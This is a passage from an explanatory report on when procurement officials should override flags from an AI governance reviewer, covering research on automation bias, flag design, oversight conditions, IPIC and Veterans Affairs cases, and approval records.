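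It also depends on having one agreed measure of success. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives judges a single aim, which is to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. The Swedish caseworkers in Rambjer's study had at least two aims, and a procurement official may have to weigh price, urgency and fair treatment of suppliers. An algorithm that scores well on one of these can still make the wrong decision. This is a reason for caution about automation, but it doesn't excuse every departure from the algorithm, since the Swedish caseworkers did worse on both aims that could be measured.

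Another reply is that averages hide rare failures. An official who can override flags can limit the damage when a database starts returning zeros or a software update changes how the AI reviewer reads exceptions. If flags are binding, the same mistake affects every proposal until someone fixes the system. An office might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions in ordinary months for this protection, provided its officials still check the files closely enough to notice a fault.

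Defenders of discretion also argue that it is hard to hold an official accountable for refusing a contract the official had no power to approve. Responsibility moves instead to the people who wrote the rules and set the thresholds. This could be an improvement if those people are easy to identify and have to answer complaints, but otherwise the supplier has nobody to argue with about the refusal.

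Keeping a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 50%, or by 30–40% in another version of the paper. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame if the defendant later committed a violent crime. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same.

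Public scrutiny doesn't seem to solve this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. An official who fears criticism may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, which is often to follow the flag.

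The argument from legitimacy is that people are entitled to a decision from someone with lawful authority, who can listen to their objections and change the result. A machine would not meet that requirement even if it were more accurate, just as a more accurate stranger would not be entitled to decide a court case. A judge blocked DOGE's grant terminations partly for lack of lawful authority.

This argument strongly supports a real hearing, but it gives much less support to discretion without one. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. It is hard to see how an override made that way was more legitimate for the defendant. An office that relies on this argument should make sure that the person who can override the flag hears from the supplier.

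On balance, the evidence doesn't justify taking away officials' power to override a governance reviewer, except on the few rules that suit an automatic block, such as a ban on barred suppliers. Flags on most other rules are too often wrong. But the bail and Swedish results make it hard to defend unlimited discretion just by assuming that a human will improve the decision.

### Ways to limit the power without removing it

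One option is to let officials override a flag only by citing facts that bear on the alleged breach, which would exclude some of what misled the worse bail judges. Sweden's employment service required caseworkers to give a reason when they departed from a recommendation of job-search assistance, and offered eight preset categories. In 86% of the 3,161 recorded cases, caseworkers typed their own reason instead. A short closed list would probably have missed many of their reasons or led them to pick one that did not fit.

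Asking officials for a reason also doesn't ensure that they give the real one. The Douglas County teams easily found reasons to reject a score once they had made up their minds. An office would do better to ask for evidence that someone else can check, such as the specification sheet for the correct laptop.

A second signature is a stronger limit, but the Allegheny result suggests that it can deter good overrides along with bad ones. The county required approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it, so a worker in doubt could avoid trouble by investigating. If a procurement office requires a second signature only for overrides, its officials will have the same incentive to let wrong flags stand. The signatory should therefore also review some accepted flags. Sweden required a committee's approval for some departures from its algorithm, but Rambjer did not estimate the committee's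 effect.

A narrower approach is to make action mandatory only for the most serious flags. Grimon and Mills considered this for children with the highest risk score. Among those whom control-group teams, working without the tool, did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory visit might well have helped. The figure was only 0.1 among those whom teams with the tool did not investigate, which means that letting staff see the score had already removed most of the benefit of a mandatory rule. An office could check whether the same is true of its own advisory flags before making them binding.

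Giving override power only to people who use it well is the most appealing option, but it would be hard to do. Angelova and colleagues raise the possibility because a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. Even with about 600 cases per judge, though, their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify those judges. Seniority would be a poor substitute, since years of experience did not distinguish them from the rest.

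A procurement office would have far less data. Suppose one official's overrides are right 80% of the time and another's 70%, and the office investigates 40 overrides by each. The worse official would have the better record about 12% of the time by luck. A more practical approach would be to pool results across officials and check which reasons for overriding tend to be right. If overrides for a wrong comparison model are nearly always right and overrides for urgency rarely are, the office can let any official make the first kind and require a second review of the other.

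## What the decision-maker should be shown

An official can tell that the reviewer compared the laptops with a cheaper model only if the flag lists the machines compared. The office can show the verdict alone or add a probability, a written rationale, the rule and passage in question, or evidence against the flag. It can also ask for the official's own view before showing any of this. Experiments on these choices have produced conflicting results, most of all for written rationales. These experiments all concern the person who decides. The supplier can't open the office's files and may need a different explanation.

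### A verdict alone, or with a probability

A bare verdict is quick to read, contains no argument that could mislead anyone, and can be useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles each. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Groups that saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding explanations or probabilities made no significant difference. However, the AI was right 60% of the time, so even the best group did little better than someone who copied every answer.

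An official shown only a verdict has nowhere to start checking it and may be less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice simply appeared on the screen. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as participants without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped, though people still declined far less often than without AI.

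Because the advice was always wrong, these results don't show how people would respond to a reviewer that is often right. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could answer "I don't know" but mostly stopped doing so. That still matters to a procurement office, where the best response to a flag is often to ask for another document. A "can't tell yet" button is worth adding, and people might use it more if pressing it sent the buyer a request for the missing document.

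A probability tells the official how much doubt to start with. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied when to show one and when to leave people out altogether. Their participants judged whether statements were true, with a link to a web search and an AI's estimate *x* of the probability that the statement was true. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The AI should therefore decide alone wherever

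*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and people should decide the rest. Suppose, for example, that people who see an estimate of 95% classify 88% of those statements correctly. Following the AI would have been right 95% of the time, so their involvement costs seven percentage points. If they classify 70% correctly when they see an estimate of 60%, their involvement gains ten.

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V*(*x*), used it to predict the accuracy of five policies, and then tested the policies on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate in those cases worked about as well, because an estimate near 50% adds little. When people had to decide every case, as they do with advisory flags, showing the estimate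 was clearly better than hiding it. A three-level "stoplight" worked about as well as the exact figure, so an office doesn't need a precise number for each contract.

These results depend on the estimates being calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true are true. A language model's own confidence may not be calibrated. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, on law-school admission questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than students who saw only the answer. An office would do better to show how often past flags of the same type were right.

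### Written rationales

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

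The published abstract reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with it. The working-paper abstract, reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), gives 19 percentage points, which is almost certainly right. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of a newer version of the study, puts agreement at roughly 75% among evaluators with AI and 54% among those without. A 19% relative increase from 54% would give only about 64%.

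Evaluators complied more often when the AI's recommendations came with rationales, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. The study's 2025 abstract reports that both AI groups outperformed the unaided one, but Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, says the newer version finds that only bare recommendations improved quality. With rationales, evaluators rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. This error is more relevant to a governance reviewer, because a flag is in effect a recommendation to stop.

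Okoone reports that the researchers thought explanations might suit compliance screening, where an organisation may want people to be cautious. The hypothetical office's costs partly support this view. An average flag there should stand, so accepting more flags indiscriminately would still save money. But an office that wants officials to accept more flags regardless of merit should openly give those flags more force, because persuading officials with fluent prose would only make their review less useful.

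Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested LLM explanations on 320 online participants. Each participant used a table of facts to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a rationale that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants followed the AI more often with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive rationales slowed people down without making them follow the AI much more. DHInsights (2026) reports a study of physicians and laypeople judging skin lesions in which explanations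 sometimes did more harm than good.

Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment had the opposite result. They gave each of 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Each row below represents 20 students.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
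|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI was right 60% of the time, so a group's overall accuracy is 0.6 times its accuracy when the AI was right plus 0.4 times its accuracy when the AI was wrong. For students shown the language model's explanations, this is 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5, or about 72.5%. Only this group beat the AI's own 60%. The explanations helped students both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, but the students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

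### Why the experiments disagree

The most likely explanation is that a rationale helps when the reader can check it against something. The answer to a law-school question follows from a short text in front of the student, so the student can find a bad step in the argument. Marusich and colleagues' tables did not contain enough information to determine whether a student passed. A participant could read that few absences suggest a pass, find this plausible, and still have no way to tell whether the prediction was right.

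Lane and colleagues' earlier paper on the innovation experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), supports this explanation. Rationales raised compliance by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones, for experts and non-experts alike. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection also overrode it more often, especially when they had a rationale. The clicks may have led to doubts or followed from them, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

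Explanations did not help with the visual puzzles, even though these also had definite answers. In a smaller puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues showed students the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation raised students' confidence but not their accuracy, perhaps because matching a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes takes effort. It's harder to explain why the experts' explanations of the law-school questions helped so much less than the language model's, since students could check both against the same text. Students rated the model's explanations as clearer, so the writing probably matters too. The experiments also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. With 20 students per group, the 72.5% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

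I expect the benefit of showing a governance reviewer's rationale to vary by rule. A short rationale is worth including when it leads the official through facts in the file, such as a price, a date or a missing approval. For a vague requirement such as "directly supports patient care", a polished paragraph is more likely to persuade the official than to help them find an error.

### Quoted evidence, and evidence against the flag

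A rationale is easier to check when it quotes the rule and the relevant passage. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation, so an office should not remove contradictions to make a flag read better.

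A flag that quotes a rule can still mislead if the quotation leaves out an exception in the next sentence, or if the reviewer's verdict did not depend on that rule. The flag should therefore link to the full clause and list the documents the reviewer read. Software should copy the quotation directly from the source, because a language model may misquote it.

Irrelevant details can prompt overrides without improving them. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI used short biographies to predict whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she", instead of words about the job, but those overrides were no more accurate. A price flag should leave out supplier details that don't bear on the price.

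The flag itself also needs to show the evidence, because people may not open it separately. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. The 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*). About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*).

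Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly if it might involve race or gender. Most of this gap disappeared when Chan removed the demographic information, which suggests that people were avoiding an uncomfortable discovery rather than extra reading. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants overrode it more often. An official under pressure to clear a contract, or to avoid blame for clearing it, could avoid explanations for similar reasons.

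People also avoided explanations simply because they didn't realise how useful they would be. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because a label based on the employment gap was probably wrong. But the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, and it rose only when researchers guided them through the reasoning. Similarly, an official who knows the laptops' specifications may not realise the value of seeing which machines the reviewer compared them with.

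A flag that lists only reasons to find a breach can also shape the official's reasoning without their noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, participants followed the agent 86% of the time. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned it. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but it meant that most of the analysis was decided by coin flips.

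Showing evidence against the flag might counteract this. According to Okoone, the innovation experiment's researchers propose testing reasons for and against side by side, but they have not yet done so. A model told to produce counterarguments may always find some, which would give officials an easy excuse to dismiss a correct flag. It would be safer to limit the counterevidence to specific facts, such as a difference between the items compared or an exception that might apply. If the reviewer finds none, it should report that in the flag.

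### A first view before the flag

An official who records a first view commits to an answer before the reviewer's verdict can influence it. TIME (2026) reports research in which people with enough time did worse when they used AI early, partly because they anchored on its framing of the problem. People who used it after thinking the task through engaged more deeply with opposing views.

But people who form a view first can also stick to a mistaken one. In Cohen and colleagues' smaller puzzle study, 27 students answered before seeing the AI's answer. When the two differed, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had rated their confidence in their own answer lowest, and 35.9% of the time if they had rated it highest. Sticking with an answer helps only if the confidence is justified, and Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave too much weight to their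 own information. The child-welfare teams that had already reached a view, as in Douglas County, also rarely changed it in response to the score.

Asking the official for a first view also has a practical problem. If only flagged contracts reach the official, the request reveals that the reviewer has found something. The office could mix in some unflagged contracts, which might also uncover missed breaches, but this adds to the workload. It takes less work to ask a narrow question before showing the verdict, such as "Which of these past purchases are comparable?" The official then has to look at the specifications but not review the whole contract.

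On this evidence, asking the official to form a first view is worth trying for serious flags that depend on judgement, such as whether an order was really urgent. It would waste time when the flag is for a missing approval, which the official can confirm directly.

### A model flag

The table shows two versions of the flag on the laptop contract. The prices and rule are invented. In both versions, the reviewer matched the laptops to past purchases by product code, so it compared them with a cheaper laptop model.

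| Part of the flag | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "High risk: significant pricing anomaly" | "Possible breach of the price rule: the unit price is 1,150 and the calculated limit is 1,035" |
| Rule | "Inconsistent with best-value principles" | "A unit price may exceed the average for comparable purchases by at most 15%, except for urgent orders" (with a link to the full rule and its start date) |
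| Evidence | "Well above prevailing market benchmarks" | Contract, page 4: 1,150 per laptop. Five past purchases, each with a link: average 900. Limit: 900 × 1.15 = 1,035 |
| Evidence against | None | Memory: 16 GB in this contract, 8 GB in all five past purchases. Urgency: no form on file, but the exception may apply |
| Reliability | "Confidence: 97%" | "The office investigated 50 price flags in full, and 16 were right" |
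| Documents read | Not stated | Contract and price schedule; no emails |
| Next step | "Recommended action: reject" | Correct the comparison and rerun; accept; override with a reason; or ask the buyer for a document |

The official can't check anything in the poor version, though it may sound more authoritative. The 97% figure is the model's own confidence, but according to the office's records, about two in three price flags are wrong. The wording also puts pressure on the official to reject the contract without identifying the rule the contract might break.

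With the better version, the official can quickly see the difference in memory and rerun the check against 16 GB machines. If the price is still too high, the flag already identifies the exception and the missing form. The official also knows to ask the buyer about emails, since the reviewer did not read any.

Nobody has tested this exact format. An office could test it on old contracts for which it knows the right answer, by giving each version to a random half of its officials and counting how many wrong and how many right flags each group overrides. Counting only agreement with the reviewer would favour whichever version was more persuasive.

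## Who may override, with how much time and what record

A clear flag is useful only if the official who reads it can act on it. The official may see immediately that the reviewer compared the laptops with weaker machines, but may have 30 other flags to clear that afternoon and a manager who dislikes overrides.

### What real authority requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for overseeing an automated system effectively. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to judge it. They also need self-control, so that they can act deliberately, and fitting intentions, because someone with enough power and knowledge still won't be a safeguard if they don't make the effort to prevent harm. All four conditions must hold at once, though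 some jobs demand more power or knowledge than others.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, builds on this list in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), but looks mainly at what employers must provide. For a procurement office, the six practical conditions are power to change the result, access to the facts, competence, time, no penalty for disagreeing, and independence from whoever proposed the contract.

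Some oversight bodies have no power to change how the system they oversee is used. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Officials also need a way to correct wrong records. In October 2024 the UK Home Office launched a border watchlist system called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Under Helios, staff had to report each error to whichever body owned the record, with no dedicated channel for doing so. Managers also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it nearly impossible to identify the record. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator,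 reprimanded the department in November 2026. Its statement, *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, says that in the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. A temporary reporting form arrived a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. A procurement official who could override the laptop flag but not fix the product code behind it would be in a similar position.

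To override competently, a person needs to know both the purchasing rules and how the reviewer fails. The EDPS recommends training people on real examples of a system's mistakes, since seeing failures directly can reduce automation bias. In the laptop case, trainees would learn that the reviewer matches products by code and doesn't check their memory.

Penalties for disagreeing can be informal. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish jobcentres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's robo-debt scheme, staff understood the debt notices well enough to stop bad ones, but performance targets rewarded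 them for the number they issued. The EDPS cites the scheme as an example of staff intentions that don't fit the role, and the employer had shaped those intentions.

An employer can have this effect without setting a target. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So an office that wants officials to disagree with the reviewer should say so explicitly. Managers should also treat a mistaken override no more harshly than a wrongly accepted flag, because if only overrides can get officials into trouble, their safest course is never to override.

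Independence matters because the person with the best information often wants the contract signed. The laptop buyer should supply the specification sheet, but someone outside the buyer's team should decide on the flag. In a small office, two purchasing teams could decide each other's flags. Any trained official can correct a factual error, but only the person or body named in the rules can grant an exception.

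For the most serious flags, a second person can decide in sequence, after seeing the first person's decision, or in parallel, without seeing it. The EDPS notes that deciding in parallel encourages independent thinking. It also takes more staff time, because both people must read the file. That time is probably worth spending on a large contract awarded without competition, but not on most laptop orders.

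### Blame without control

An official who lacks these conditions may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which the public held a human operator responsible for a system the operator only partly controlled. Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

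One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A pipe that kept clogging had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

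The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the EDPS, ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots failed to correct a stall. They lacked adequate training to fly the aircraft by hand in that situation.

Elish's concept applies when the organisation has withheld the means of deciding well. It would be a poor excuse for an official who had an hour, a clear file and no pressure, and still ignored an obvious breach, and Elish doesn't deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes. People who lack the means of deciding well may not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions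 and the crash. An office in this position would have an official who signs every decision but feels little responsibility for the result.

### IPIC and the easier choice

Small differences in effort can also weaken an official's authority. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for enforcement steps, such as preparation for removal from the UK. A caseworker accepts each recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, worked out how the tool operates from partly redacted training manuals and other documents, and complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025.

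Caseworkers who reject a recommendation must choose a reason from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". They must also give a reason for putting one on hold, but not for accepting one. In the part of IPIC that prepares removals, they have 20 days to change a rejection and five to change an acceptance. In the part that handles failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit, both kinds of decision take effect when the next weekly batch arrives.

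In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with IPIC, or at least to make the tool comply with the law.

The Home Office had described its position a year earlier, during a dispute over a freedom of information request. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that IPIC only makes recommendations. It also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters it in the main casework system. The department also checks a random sample from the tool's data and rules every year. According to its training manual, the reasons for rejections help it find faults in the rules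 or the data.

That is a sensible use of reasons, but if caseworkers explain only their rejections, the Home Office can't tell which acceptances someone checked. Caseworkers may also be under pressure to clear cases quickly, even without a target for acceptances. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no figures. Accepting and rejecting may differ less in effort than the complaint suggests, since both can involve updating another system.

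The difference in time limits is harder to defend. There may be an administrative reason for it, since the department has to act on acceptances at some point, but the shorter limit applies to the decision that can lead to someone's removal. A caseworker who learns of a pending asylum claim on day ten can no longer change the acceptance in IPIC and would have to stop the case some other way.

None of this proves that caseworkers accept bad recommendations. Testing that would require comparing a sample of accepted recommendations with the underlying files. In its 2024 notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as a tool that only makes recommendations, but that ruling concerned which documents the department had to release. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the later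 complaint. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome as of May 2026. The Helios reprimand concerned a different system. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* reported that, around the time of that reprimand, an ICO spokesperson said the regulator was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration.

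A procurement office can avoid this argument by making it as easy to override a flag as to accept it. Both should take the same number of steps, and the official should be able to reverse either choice until the office signs the contract or tells the supplier that it won't.

### How long Veterans Affairs staff had to object

Before the Department of Veterans Affairs had its AI tool, one employee had a few hours to defend a contract, and replies were limited to 255 characters. ProPublica doesn't report how long staff had to object to the tool's list.

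The earlier procedure still shows how an objection can fail. The internal email that set the character limit told staff that a contract was on a list for possible termination. Anyone who objected had to go up the chain of command with one sentence on why the contract was essential. Cancellation was apparently the default, and the person who knew the contract had to persuade a superior to pursue the objection.

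The tool arrived in mid-March 2025 and flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote it, told ProPublica that he gave department employees the list with the flagged contracts at the top, and that nobody terminated a contract "without human review". After a forum held by members of Congress, ProPublica quoted a department spokesman who described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the experts responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. But many employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

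Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, also doubted the department's account. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), they asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate, among other things, how much the experts were involved and when. The department had said on 3 March that its experts could stop any cancellation they thought would harm veterans. According to the senators, it cancelled hundreds of contracts, many of them within several days, and then restored dozens a few days later. Some objections evidently succeeded, although the reversals came after someone had leaked a list of more than 870 contracts to Congress and the press. That episode also predated the AI tool.

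The committee's Democratic staff counted more than 650 cancellations between 20 January and 30 May. Even if every one of those contracts had been on the tool's list, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would not have been cancelled by then. The department therefore didn't simply cancel everything the tool flagged. It is unknown whether anyone had properly reviewed the remaining contracts or was still working through the list.

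Lack of staff would not have justified skipping the review. The department had nearly 500,000 employees, and reviewing 2,000 flags at 20 minutes each takes about 667 hours, or roughly a month's work for four people. Reading all 76,000 of its contracts at the same pace would have taken more than 25,000 hours, or a month's work for about 150 people. An organisation that can't spare that many people can extend the deadline or review fewer contracts.

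### Asking for reasons

An office can require reasons for overrides only, for every choice, or for a random sample of all choices. In the table, the hypothetical office gets 280 flags a month, 190 of them wrong and 90 right. Its officials override 60% of the wrong flags and 20% of the right ones, for a total of 132 overrides, and take two minutes to write each reason.

| Reasons required for | Reasons a month | Hours a month | Main drawback |
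|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 132 | 4.4 | Accepting becomes the easier choice |
| Every choice | 280 | 9.3 | Officials may start pasting in stock sentences |
| A random fifth of all choices | 56 | 1.9 | Most overrides have no written explanation |

Requiring reasons only from people who override a recommendation can be right when the recommendations deserve enough trust. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to give reasons only when they departed from medical guidelines, and inappropriate prescribing fell, but those guidelines deserved more trust than the average flag. When about two in three flags are wrong, extra work for each override discourages many overrides the office needs. The rule also disadvantages the supplier, because if the official accepts the laptop flag and the office drops the contract, there will be no written reason to give the supplier.

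Requiring a reason for every choice removes that imbalance and takes this office only about nine hours a month, but officials may write "agree with flag" 148 times. Requiring reasons for a random sample takes less time and can produce better explanations, provided the software picks the cases after the official has recorded a choice but before it takes effect. Officials who know in advance which decisions they will have to explain could save their effort for those.

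A combination would probably work best. The official links every decision to the evidence that settled it, such as the specification sheet for an override or the page with the price for an acceptance. This takes seconds and is harder to fake than a sentence. The software then asks for a fuller explanation in a random fifth of cases. When wrongly accepting or wrongly overriding a flag could do serious harm, the office should ask for a written reason for either decision every time.

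### What the record should hold

The log entry "approved by Alice" doesn't record which draft Alice approved or what she had read. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter record for AI systems that need human approval before an irreversible step. It stores the evidence the person saw, their identity and credentials, the version of the policy, the time, and a hash of the exact item they approved. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.

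Before the irreversible step, a separate program checks the record against the pending action. Only this program has the credential needed to carry out the action, and it blocks the action if anything doesn't match. If the official overrides the price flag at 1,150 per laptop and the buyer then changes the price to 1,250, the hash will no longer match, and the purchasing system would block the order until someone reviewed the new version.

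For the laptops, the record of an override might look like this:

| Item | Example | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proposal | Contract draft 3 and its hash | Whether anyone changed the contract afterwards |
| What the official saw | The flag as displayed, the five past purchases, the specification sheet | Whether the file supported the decision |
| Reviewer version | Model, date of the run, instructions, and the price rule then in force | Whether a later change explains a different result |
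| Decision and reason | Override: urgent-order exception, form attached | Whether the exception applied |
| Names | The official, and the person who confirmed the urgency | Whether both had the authority and were independent of the buyer |
| Time | Opened 10:02, decided 10:19, 14 other flags waiting | Whether the official had time to look |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design doesn't include the number of waiting flags, but it is worth adding. A record that names the official but omits their working conditions makes it easy to blame them for failures they had little control over (a "moral crumple zone").

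Such a record shows what was on the screen but not whether the official read it, and it leaves out phone calls unless someone writes a note. The check is useless if the buyer can place the order through another system. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not compare it with an approval system in live use.

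Managers may use these records to rank officials by how often they override or how fast they work, which would bring back the penalty for disagreeing. Auditors need the records to check whether officials have real authority, but an official's line manager usually needs only enough of them to fix a particular mistake.

### Paying for the time

At 20 minutes each, 280 flags take 5,600 minutes, or about 93 hours a month, which is around two and a half weeks of one person's time. If the office gives an official two hours a day for flags, the official has 42 hours over 21 working days, or nine minutes per flag. Flags also arrive unevenly. If 100 of them come in the last week of the financial year, reviewing them at 20 minutes each will take about 33 hours that week.

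Review time is worth paying for if it improves the decisions. With the same error costs as before, officials who override 60% of wrong flags and 20% of right ones save the office about 240,000 a month compared with letting every flag stand, or roughly 2,600 for each of the 93 hours. But if nine minutes is too short and they override 30% of the right flags instead, the office is worse off than if they had let every flag stand. On these figures, an office that can't fund careful review would do better to let the flags stand, or to switch off the tests that produce the largest number of wrong flags.

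Grouping repeated flags is a safer way to save time. One careful decision could have settled most of ALICE's repeated false alerts about medicine-manufacturing certificates. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow a system to reuse an earlier decision if the policy hasn't changed, the new case matches the old one on everything relevant, and the first person's credentials are still valid. The system must also write a new record that points to the original decision. If the matching is too loose, the system will apply the decision to cases it doesn't fit. For example, a certificate alert needs a new decision if the tender does require the certificate before the award.

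Working time is different from the deadline, since a flag may need 20 minutes of reading and three days of waiting for the buyer to find an email. The office could measure how long a month's flags take and set each deadline so that nine in ten cases meet it, stopping the clock while the official waits for a document. The few that run over can go to a deputy.

### Why vigilance costs more as the reviewer improves

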